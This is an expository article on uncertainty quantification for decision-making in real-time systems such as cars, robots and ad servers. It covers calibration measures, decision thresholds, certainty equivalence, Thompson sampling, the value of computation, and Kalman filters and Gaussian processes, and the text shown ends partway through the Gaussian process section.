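# Uncertainty quantification for decision-making, and why it is hard to use in real-time systems

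## What an uncertainty estimate is and what a deadline allows

Uncertainty quantification means attaching a probability, a range or a full probability distribution to a model's output, so that whoever acts on the output can weigh the risk that it is wrong. Physicists have long treated a measurement without an error bar as incomplete. In machine learning, uncertainty quantification is needed largely for systems that act on their predictions. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the examples of a detector that triggers an alarm and a controller that selects a gain. Many such systems must also act by a deadline. An uncertainty estimate is useful to them only if it improves the action and arrives before the action is due, and a method may meet only one of these conditions.

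A car approaches a pedestrian standing near the kerb. A neural network reads the camera image and predicts that in one second the person will be 1 m back from the edge of the road. If the car uses only this best guess, it can drive on. A predictive distribution contains more information. It gives the model's probability for every possible outcome for one input, here every place the pedestrian might be. Suppose it is a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the same 1 m. If its standard deviation is 0.3 m, the chance that the person will be in the road is about 0.04%. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the chance is about 16%. A careful driver would treat these two cases very differently, even though the best guess is the same in both.

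When the only question is whether the pedestrian steps out, the predictive distribution reduces to a single probability. That probability is still more informative than a label, because a network that outputs only the more likely answer gives "stays on the pavement" whether the risk of stepping out is 1% or 45%.

### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more training data would not remove it. The pedestrian may not yet have decided whether to cross, so two identical images can precede different outcomes. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that sensor noise has the same effect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A network trained on thousands of adults in daylight but hardly anyone on crutches at night has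 no good basis for predicting how such a person will move.

The two combine in a simple way. Training data rarely single out one setting of a network's parameters, and the posterior is the distribution over those settings after the data have been taken into account. For an outcome $y$ and parameters $\theta$, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the split as the law of total variance:

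$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the spread that would remain if the parameters were known, averaged over the plausible parameter settings. The epistemic term measures how much the predicted mean varies across those settings. Suppose three equally plausible settings place the pedestrian 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 m from the road, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The aleatoric variance is 0.09 m² and the epistemic variance is about 0.11 m². The middle setting alone gives a 0.04% chance that the pedestrian is in the road. Averaging all three gives about 0.8%, roughly 18 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the setting that places the pedestrian closest.

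The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and its inputs. A die roll is random to a model given only the fact that someone threw the die, but a model given the exact throw and the physics could in principle predict it. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something extra can shrink the aleatoric part. If the car's network also received the direction of the pedestrian's gaze, some of what looked like chance would become predictable. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention. Haußmann and colleagues accept this for most practical cases but exempt quantum events such as radioactive decay, which no richer model could predict with certainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds that researchers use the two terms for different quantities,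 so figures labelled "epistemic" in different systems are a poor basis for comparison.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use, is a source of epistemic uncertainty. It is an unusual one because collecting more of the original kind of data will not remove it. Whether a model's reported uncertainty rises when the shift occurs depends on the method, according to Haußmann and colleagues.

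### When a probability is a good one

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a forecaster can achieve it while ignoring the case at hand.

In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a crossing 1,000 times, and a pedestrian steps out on 50 of those approaches. One forecaster always states the base rate, 5%. A second states 41% on 100 of the approaches, where 41 people step out, and 1% on the other 900, where 9 do. Both are perfectly calibrated. Slowing early carries a penalty of 1 unit for lost time. If someone steps out and the car has not slowed, it must make an emergency stop, which carries a penalty of 10 units. Slowing is therefore worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 10%. With the first forecaster, the car never slows and makes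 50 emergency stops, for a total penalty of 500 units. With the second, it slows 100 times and makes 9 emergency stops, for a total of 190 units. Different penalties would change the totals, but the base-rate forecast would still lead to the same action on every approach.

An uncertainty estimate also needs sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive its predictive distributions are. Sharpness is useful only with some calibration, because a decisive prediction can still be wrong. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes a tension between the two, because more informative predictions are harder to calibrate.

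Two measures of probabilistic error recur in the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by their stated probability and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|f_m - \bar p_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average stated probability and $f_m$ is the observed frequency of the event. For a classifier with many labels, the usual version uses the probability of the top label and how often that label was right. Both forecasters at the crossing have an ECE of zero. If the attentive one had overstated the risk on the 100 dangerous approaches, giving 61% when the true figure was 41%, the ECE would be 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02.

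Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and averages its negative logarithm:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A lower NLL is better. With natural logarithms, an observed outcome to which the forecaster gave 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.1% adds 6.9, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. For a continuous quantity such as position, the density at the observed value replaces the probability. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true distribution. It rewards both calibration and sharpness. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.199 and the attentive one 0.118. The version of the attentive forecaster that gives 61% scores 0.126 and leads the car to the same actions as before, though ECE alone would rank it below the base-rate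 forecaster.

The same reversal appears in a comparison by Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The other is certain and correct 99% of the time, and otherwise says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but using its forecasts gives an expected payoff at least as high in every possible decision problem. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, and in a finite sample it can penalise honest forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probability each time gets an ECE of at least one third, while a constant forecast of 0.5 gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model will help with decisions.

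Some methods output a range or a set of labels instead of probabilities. The test for these is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range or set. A method's 90% intervals should contain the true value in 90% of cases, but this is normally an average over all cases. If 80% of journeys take place by day, with 99% coverage, and the rest at night, with 54% coverage, overall coverage is still 90%. Coverage also depends on the test data resembling the training data. Haußmann and colleagues compared the 95% intervals of four methods on a small constructed regression problem. All four had good coverage within the range of the training data, but their coverage departed from 95% once the test included points outside that range.

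### How long there is to compute

A forward pass is one evaluation of a neural network on one input, and is used here as the unit of computation. Latency is the time from the arrival of an input to the answer. Tail latency is the latency of the slowest requests, for example the slowest 1%. Average latency can be misleading because a system that acts repeatedly will often have slow requests. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and 1% of them are delayed, a delay occurs every two seconds on average.

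A single late answer counts as a failure of the system under a hard deadline, whereas under a soft deadline it does some harm but the system carries on. Soft deadlines can still be strict, as in online advertising. When a web page has space for an advertisement, Google invites bids from other companies' servers. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* sets a deadline for these bids, typically between 80 and 1,000 ms including network time. Google excludes late bids from the auction, but a bidder only has to be on time for 85% of requests, and Google throttles those that consistently fall short.

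Controllers have much less time. Their deadline is the control period, the fixed time between two commands. The robot arm in *Becoming a Fruit Ninja* (2026) intercepts flying objects. Its tracking controller issues a command every 1 ms, the rate the arm requires, while a separate planner runs at 50 Hz, or one plan every 20 ms. Each plan also takes about 20 ms to compute. An object flying at 5 m/s travels 10 cm in that time, so the planner has to aim at where the object will be when the plan is ready. The two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026) also has a 1 kHz loop, and a 16 kHz loop inside the motor drives. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the network that controls the robot runs at 50 Hz.

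Some uncertainty methods strain these limits. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) cites a delay of about 40 ms for a recent real-time version of the Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns a function together with its uncertainty. That is two periods at 50 Hz. The paper also warns that computing delays occasionally exceed their nominal upper bound.

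Advertising and recommendation services have roughly a tenth of a second to respond. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xiao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports end-to-end latency below 100 ms on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, at more than 500 requests a second on each graphics processor. The request rate is the tighter constraint. It leaves an average of 2 ms of processor time per request, which is possible only because the processor handles many requests at once. Running thirty passes side by side could shorten the wait, but it would still need roughly thirty times the processors. Enlarging Kuaishou's network from 0.16 to 0.50 billion parameters raised revenue by 0.53% but cut the number of requests served per second to a third of what it had been.

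At the other extreme, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates uncertainty by running each forecast 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, at a horizontal resolution of around 9 km, according to its *Medium-range forecasts*. This set of runs, called an ensemble, can't begin until the observations have been processed, which takes several hours. Under the schedule ECMWF last updated in May 2026, the ensemble that starts from conditions at midnight UTC reaches users between 06:40 and 07:40, and the last products derived from it follow at 08:01. ECMWF's AI-based ensemble is released on the same schedule.

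The table sets these budgets against a network whose forward pass takes 20 ms, counting only passes that run one after another.

| System | Example | Time budget | 20 ms passes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tracking loop | *Becoming a Fruit Ninja*, *AthenaZero* | 1 ms | None |
| Robot planner or steering network | *Becoming a Fruit Ninja*, *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* | 20 ms | 1, with nothing to spare |
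| Advertising service | Xiao and colleagues | Under 100 ms | At most 4 |
| Global weather forecast | ECMWF | Hours | 180,000 per hour |

The number of passes needed for an uncertainty estimate depends on the method. Bayesian methods commonly sample from the posterior and ensembles run several trained networks, while other models output a distribution in one pass. Gillis and Trappenberg list the computation sampling methods need at run time as the number of samples times that of a single network. If one pass takes 20 ms, 30 samples run in sequence take 600 ms, which is thirty control periods for the humanoid robot and six times the advertising deadline. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 8 m, compared with 28 cm during a single pass.

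## Theory: what uncertainty is worth to a decision and how much computing it deserves

Whether a car should take 600 ms to compute thirty samples depends on how much they improve its next action. Decision theory quantifies that improvement by assigning a loss to each combination of action and outcome and ranking the actions by their average loss.

### Thresholds and quantiles

Let $L(a,y)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. For an input $x$, the action with the lowest expected loss is

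$$a^*(x)=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\bigl[L(a,y)\bigr]$$

Simeone derives this rule from the aim of doing well on average over all inputs. That average can be optimized separately for each input, so making the best decision for each input as it arrives also gives the best overall average. Each decision depends on the input only through the predictive distribution $p(y\mid x)$.

Suppose braking carries a loss of 1 unit and always prevents a collision, and a collision carries a loss of 1,000. If the probability of a collision without braking is $p$, the expected loss is 1 for braking and $1000p$ for driving on, so the car should brake whenever $p$ exceeds 0.001. This threshold is the loss from braking divided by the loss it prevents. If braking prevented only 80% of collisions, the threshold would rise to 1/800, or 0.00125.

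With a threshold this low, ignorance about the model can change the action. In the earlier example of three parameter settings, suppose that a pedestrian in the road means a collision. A car that relies on the middle setting's 0.04% drives on, while one that uses the average of about 0.8% brakes. The rule uses only the average, so it makes no difference to a single decision with nothing more to learn whether the 0.8% comes from chance or from ignorance.

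Many decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to act. Inventory researchers study a simple case called the newsvendor problem. A seller orders a quantity $q$ before knowing the demand $D$, loses $c_u$ for each unit of unmet demand and loses $c_o$ for each unit left over. Imagine ordering one more unit. With probability $F(q)$, demand is no higher than $q$ and the extra unit costs $c_o$. Otherwise it saves $c_u$. Ordering more pays until the two balance:

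$$c_o F(q) = c_u\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(q^*)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

*Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero. If each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1, the ratio is 0.9, and the seller should stock up to the 90% quantile, the level that demand stays below 90% of the time.

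For normally distributed demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that means ordering about 126 units. The average cost is then 35, compared with 80 for ordering the mean. An estimate of the spread can be useful even if it is inexact. A seller who wrongly believes the standard deviation is 10 orders 113 units and pays 44 on average, but still gets about four-fifths of the possible saving.

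Some systems supply a set of outcomes instead of probabilities. Simeone proves that a suitably chosen set is enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who wants the lowest loss that can be guaranteed with, say, 95% probability. The decision-maker picks the action whose worst case within the set is least bad. This places no limit on the loss in the remaining 5% of cases. A 95% set can leave out a collision that has a 1% probability, and the car then drives on even though that probability is ten times the threshold for braking. Chance constraints, which some controllers use to cap the probability of a violation, also limit how often things go wrong but not how badly.

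### Which errors in a probability matter

Two models with the same expected calibration error (ECE) can lead to very different losses. Suppose both have an ECE of 0.01, which is ten times the braking threshold. The first predicts a risk of 0.0005 on every approach when the true risk is 0.0105, so the car never brakes and its expected loss is 10.5 units per approach, compared with 1 if it always braked. The second predicts 30% when the true risk is 31%. The car brakes at either value, so the error adds no loss.

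Binning can completely hide calibration errors that lead to bad decisions. With ten bins of equal width, every probability below 0.1 falls in the same bin. A model might give 0.0005 on half of all approaches, where the true risk is 0.0025, and 0.0025 on the other half, where the true risk is 0.0005. The bin's average prediction equals its average risk, so the measured ECE is zero. The car brakes on the safer half and drives through the more dangerous half, for an average loss of 1.75. Ignoring the model and always braking would give an average loss of 1, and correct probabilities would give 0.75.

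ECE computed without bins limits the loss from trusting a forecast, but the limit grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) defines the calibration decision loss as the most that anyone could lose by trusting a forecast, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is at most twice the ECE. An error of 0.01 in the probability shifts the expected payoff of any action by at most 0.01, so in the worst case the chosen action looks 0.01 better than it is and the best action looks 0.01 worse. In the braking problem, the payoffs span 1,000 units, so an ECE of 0.01 guarantees only that the car loses at most 20 units per approach, which is useless when braking loses only 1 unit.

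Data alone will not settle a probability this small. Simeone gives a bound that makes no assumption about the form of the distribution. With $n$ records of the same situation and two possible outcomes, the true probability lies within

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed frequency, with a confidence of at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, 10,000 records give an $r$ of about 0.015. A decision-maker who guards against the worst probability in that range would brake every time. Shrinking $r$ to 0.001 takes about 2.2 million records of one situation, and few situations on a road recur that often. A system that acts on risks of this size therefore depends on its model's assumptions to carry information from one situation to another.

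Decision calibration, a concept from Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, narrows the requirement to errors that affect the available choices. For one decision-maker with a fixed set of actions, it comes down to a condition on each action $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p(x)-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the forecast leads to action } a\}\bigr]=0$$

Here $\hat p(x)$ is the stated probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The average stated risk must match the actual frequency both among the approaches where the car brakes and among those where it drives on. The model with a measured ECE of zero fails this test, but a model that gives 20% where the truth is 40%, and 40% equally often where the truth is 20%, can pass because the car brakes in both cases.

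The condition guarantees that following the forecast does at least as well on average as using the same forecast with a rule meant for different costs, and that the decision-maker's expected loss matches the average loss that occurs. Because both guarantees hold only on average, neither protects a particular pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues require the condition to hold for every loss function with a given number of actions. The data needed grows polynomially with the number of actions and classes, whereas full calibration of a many-class forecast can need exponentially more. Their algorithm searches for the division of forecasts into action groups with the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in each group to correct that group's average error, and repeats.

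They tested it on images of skin lesions in seven categories. For the decision of whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much larger than the model predicted before recalibration, and the two almost matched afterwards. In a second test, with 500 random loss functions and three actions, about five rounds of correction closed much of the gap between predicted and actual loss, but the actual loss fell only slightly. Most of the benefit was in knowing the loss in advance, which helps a hospital plan its budget more than choose a treatment.

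### When error bars leave the action unchanged

There is an important class of problems in which the best action depends only on the best guess. Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane has mean $m$ and variance $v$. The controller shifts the car by $u$, a random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$ follows, and the cost is the squared final distance plus $\rho u^2$ for the effort of steering. The expected cost is

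$$(m+u)^2+\rho u^2+v+\sigma^2$$

The variances add to the cost but do not depend on $u$, so they do not change the best shift, which is $u=-m/(1+\rho)$. If $\rho$ is 1 and the car appears to be 0.4 m to the right, the controller should move it 0.2 m to the left, whether the standard deviation of the measurement is 5 cm or 50 cm.

Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence. It extends to long sequences of decisions when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The controller still needs variances to combine its sensor readings into a best guess, but these variances do not depend on the readings, so an engineer can calculate them before the system runs. Estimating uncertainty in real time would then not improve the controller's decisions.

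The quadratic cost is the assumption that fails most plainly in safety problems, because a collision makes the cost jump. Suppose the ideal distance for a car to pass a pedestrian is 1 m, and the cost is the squared difference from that distance in metres, plus 1,000 if there is a collision. If the error in the pedestrian's estimated position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the best clearance is 1 m. If the standard deviation is 50 cm, the best clearance is about 1.77 m, with an expected cost of 0.8, compared with about 23 for keeping to 1 m.

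A best guess can also be an action that nobody would take. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a middle lane that leads to a fork, where about half of drivers steer left and half steer right. The average steering angle minimises the expected squared error, but it points straight at the divider and leads to a crash.

Certainty equivalence can also fail when the control is limited, for example by a maximum braking force. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that under such limits it holds for a one-step problem, but over longer horizons it holds only for some of the possible states. Certainty equivalence also fails if an action changes how much the controller will know later. For linear dynamics and quadratic cost, a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, recounted in *State-Dependent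 Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), states that certainty equivalence holds if and only if the control has no influence on the future variance of the state estimate. A camera that measures more accurately at close range is enough to violate this condition, because driving closer reduces that variance.

Controlling a system from the best guess alone can still work well. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) studies a linear system whose dynamics the controller has to learn. Treating the fitted model as the truth adds a cost that grows with the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. The method achieved a lower cost than earlier ones that allowed for model uncertainty. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*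 (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that for nonlinear systems the approach is no longer optimal, but the loss has an upper bound if costs and dynamics are smooth, which a collision cost is not.

Model predictive control (MPC) re-plans a short future trajectory at every control period and carries out its first step. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) notes that planning with a single nominal model is simple and takes little computing, while robust versions that allow for model errors are often too conservative. Uncertainty estimates have to improve on this baseline, and they are most likely to do so near obstacles and physical limits.

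### When acting also gathers data

For a single choice, a decision-maker can combine chance and ignorance into one probability. The distinction matters when the same choice will come up again, because trying an option reduces ignorance about it. A newsvendor who sells out learns only that demand was at least as high as the stock. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) analyses ordering from such records. Stocking more than the 90% quantile of demand this week costs money, but it may reveal demand that the records have missed.

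Thompson sampling is a simple way to act on this. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments, and it now runs in online advertising and recommendation, according to Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*. For options that either succeed or fail, each round has four steps:

1. Keep a posterior over each option's success rate. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, starting from no preference among rates, this is a Beta$(s+1,\,f+1)$ distribution.
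2. Draw one random success rate from each posterior.
3. Choose the option with the highest draw.
4. Observe the result and add it to that option's count.

Suppose advertisement A has had 60 successes and 40 failures, and advertisement B has had one of each. The posterior means are about 0.60 and 0.50, so a rule that always picks the higher mean chooses A and learns nothing more about B. Thompson sampling picks B about 36% of the time, which is also the posterior probability that B is better. If B then fails ten times in a row, its chance of selection falls to about one in 3,000. Thompson sampling explores less as uncertainty about the success rates shrinks, even though each response is as random as before.

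The draws should reflect only epistemic uncertainty. If the system drew simulated clicks instead of success rates, it would keep switching to the worse advertisement forever, because individual clicks are random. A model that reports only total uncertainty is therefore adequate for the braking rule but not for Thompson sampling.

Researchers measure such methods by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Qu and colleagues show that the regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, under mild conditions on the rewards. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is ten times larger, so the bound per round is ten times smaller. Qu and colleagues also derived a policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regrets, and in simulations it had substantially lower total regret than Thompson sampling.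 Computing that policy requires solving an equation over all possible states of belief, whereas Thompson sampling needs only one posterior draw per option. Thompson sampling therefore suits an advertising server with a tenth of a second to respond, but it is much less suitable for a car, because trying the worse option could cause a collision.

### When to stop computing

The rules so far treat the predictive distribution as given, but in a real-time system, computing it takes time that the action could have used. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013, dating from 1987) separates the value of a better answer from the loss caused by waiting for it. Its example is an automated system treating an intensive-care patient with worsening respiratory symptoms. More computation gives a more precise probability that the patient has a certain condition,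 but any answer loses value as the patient waits. The net value rises to a peak and then declines, so the system should stop computing at the peak even though its estimate is still improving.

The best method also depends on urgency. When there is time, a slow simulation is best. If the patient's oxygen supply deteriorates, a simplified model that improves faster at the start is better, and if blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be better still. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the argument, not from hospital measurements.

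Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a stopping rule, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out. In a version that looks one step ahead, the value of a computation $c$ with result $r$ is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\min_a\mathbb{E}[L(a,y)]-\mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\min_a\mathbb{E}[L(a,y)\mid r]\Bigr]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the expected loss from acting now, and the second is the expected loss from acting on the result. When no available computation has a positive value, the system should act. A computation that cannot change the action is not worth running, even if it makes the estimate more precise. For example, if the collision risk is already at 30%, the car should brake without drawing the remaining samples.

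More computing can change the decision when the estimated risk is near the threshold. Suppose a quick estimate puts the risk at 0.0008, so driving on has an expected loss of 0.8 units. Another 100 ms of computing has an 80% chance of showing that the risk is 0.0001 and a 20% chance of showing that it is 0.0036. The car would drive on in the first case and brake in the second, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The computation is therefore worth 0.52 units before counting the delay.

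A car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m in 100 ms, and how much that delay matters depends on how far away the pedestrian is. The car needs about 28.6 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the pedestrian is 60 m away, the delay matters very little. At 30 m, the car stops with 1.4 m to spare if it brakes at once, but hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h if it brakes 100 ms later. Thirty passes of 20 ms each would use up 12 m, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 44 km/h.

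Calculating the value of computation also takes time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that a system that tried would probably do worse than one that just computed the answer. Still, rules that consider only the immediate benefit of a computation have outperformed planners without such rules. A designer can also set a rule in advance, such as drawing more samples only when the first few put the estimated risk near the threshold. The timing experiments cover this kind of adaptive sampling.

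### A few samples or a hundred thousand

The number of samples worth drawing for a decision depends on how rare the important outcome is. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) analyses choices between two options, one of which is right. Let $p \ge 1/2$ be the posterior probability that the more probable option is right. A decision-maker with the full posterior picks that option and is right with probability $p$. One who draws $k$ samples from the posterior and follows the majority picks it with probability $q$, and is right with probability $qp+(1-q)(1-p)$.

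At $p=0.7$, one sample gives 58% accuracy, five samples give 63% and the full posterior gives 70%. The averages below assume that every value of $p$ from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely.

| Samples drawn | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a guess) | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample provides two-thirds of the attainable improvement. Vul and colleagues then accounted for time and found that, when the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, a single sample gives the most reward per unit of time whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. Choices among more options justify more samples, up to 75 within the range they tested.

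These results depend on all mistakes being equally bad. Vul and colleagues point to Russian roulette as an exception, because a player who imagines only a few outcomes may never imagine the fatal one. The braking decision is similar, but the probability is much smaller. If the true collision risk is 0.01, ten times the threshold, there is a 74% chance that none of thirty sampled futures contains a collision, and a car that relied on them would then drive on. The smallest nonzero estimate that thirty samples can give is 1/30, which is 33 times the threshold.

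The relative standard error of a probability estimated from $N$ independent samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% takes 99,900 samples. The estimate then has about a two-thirds chance of being within 10% of the truth, and a 95% chance would take about 384,000 samples. The computing time depends on how each sample is produced. If a network outputs a distribution, drawing random samples from it takes little computing. If each sample needs a 20 ms forward pass, running 99,900 of them in sequence takes 33 minutes.

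Deciding whether to act can take far less computation than estimating the risk accurately. A car that brakes if any of 300 sampled futures contains a collision will fail to brake about 5% of the time when the collision risk is 0.01, and will brake needlessly about 3% of the time when the risk is 0.0001. Large numbers of samples are necessary only when the risk is close to the braking threshold, where braking and not braking have almost the same expected loss.

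Another way to reduce the number of samples is importance sampling, which draws dangerous outcomes more often than they occur and then reduces their weight to compensate. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar, and *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that giving extreme events extra attention can be a rational use of limited time. In the ideal case, half the draws are collisions and each one counts for 0.002. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes 100 samples instead of 99,900. Getting near that ideal requires knowing beforehand where the collisions are, and a danger the designer overlooked may receive no samples.

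A formula for the tail probability can make sampling unnecessary. If the pedestrian's distance from the road follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the pedestrian is in the road is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A processor can evaluate this almost instantly. For a mean of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the result is the 0.04% from the earlier example, so the car drives on.

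The formula assumes that the normal curve's tail has the right shape. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks similar near the centre but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a risk of 0.38%, about nine times as high, which means the car should brake. In 1,000 similar situations, the normal curve predicts 0.4 cases of a pedestrian in the road and the heavier-tailed one about 4, so telling the two curves apart reliably takes well over a thousand records. A formula also exists only for simple events, such as a position beyond a line. When the danger depends on how the car and the pedestrian react to each other over several seconds, the system usually has to simulate possible futures and count the dangerous ones.

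## Bayesian methods: how they work and what they must compute

The braking rule and Thompson sampling both start from a probability distribution, and a real-time system has to compute that distribution before the deadline. Bayesian methods begin with a prior, which describes what is plausible before any data arrive, and turn it into a posterior with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

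Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, $p(\theta)$ is the prior, and $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data $D$ if $\theta$ were the true value. A computer can calculate the posterior exactly, with very little arithmetic, for a few kinds of model. Neural networks are not among them, so practical methods replace their posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute.

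### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter tracks a hidden state, such as a pedestrian's position, from a stream of noisy measurements. It assumes that the state changes linearly, that each measurement depends linearly on the state, and that all the noise is Gaussian with known variances. The posterior is then always Gaussian, so the filter has to store only a mean and a variance.

Suppose the prior puts the pedestrian 10 m away with a variance of 4 m², and a sensor with a variance of 1 m² measures 12 m. The update is

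$$K=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.8,\qquad \text{mean}=10+0.8\,(12-10)=11.6,\qquad \text{variance}=(1-0.8)\times 4=0.8$$

The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. The sensor's variance is a quarter of the prior's, so the new mean lies four-fifths of the way from the prior mean to the reading. The general formula for linear models with Gaussian noise gives the same numbers. It adds the inverse variances, 1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25, so the posterior variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses this formula as its standard of comparison.

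The pedestrian moves between measurements, so the filter adds variance before each one. If it adds 0.5 m² per step, the variance rises from 0.8 to 1.3 and falls to about 0.57 after the next measurement. Within a few steps it settles into a cycle, rising to 1 before each measurement and falling to 0.5 after it.

Each update takes the same amount of computation however many measurements came before, because the last mean and variance summarise them all. When the state has several components, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, and the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of components. Position and velocity in two dimensions make four components, so an update takes a few hundred multiplications, which fits easily into a 1 ms control period.

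The variances do not depend on the readings, which saves computing under certainty equivalence but is also a weakness. If the sensor had read 20 m instead of 12 m, the mean would have jumped to 18 m and the variance would still have been 0.8, even though 20 m is about 4.5 standard deviations from the filter's prediction. If the pedestrian breaks into a run or the assumed noise level is wrong, the reported uncertainty stays the same unless an engineer adds a separate check for surprising readings.

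### Gaussian processes

A Kalman filter needs an equation for how the state changes. A Gaussian process can learn an unknown function, such as the error in a robot's equations of motion, from examples. Its prior treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, and a kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, give the usual choice:

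$$k(z,z')=\lambda\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\eta}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the prior variance and $\eta$ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Given $N$ training inputs with observed values $Y$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive mean and variance at a new input $z_*$ are

$$\mu(z_*)=k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}Y$$

$$v(z_*)=k(z_*,z_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

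The $N\times N$ matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and the vector $k_*$ holds those between the new input and each training input. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is the prior variance minus the part the data explain. This is the variance of the function's value, so $\sigma^2$ must be added when predicting a new noisy observation.

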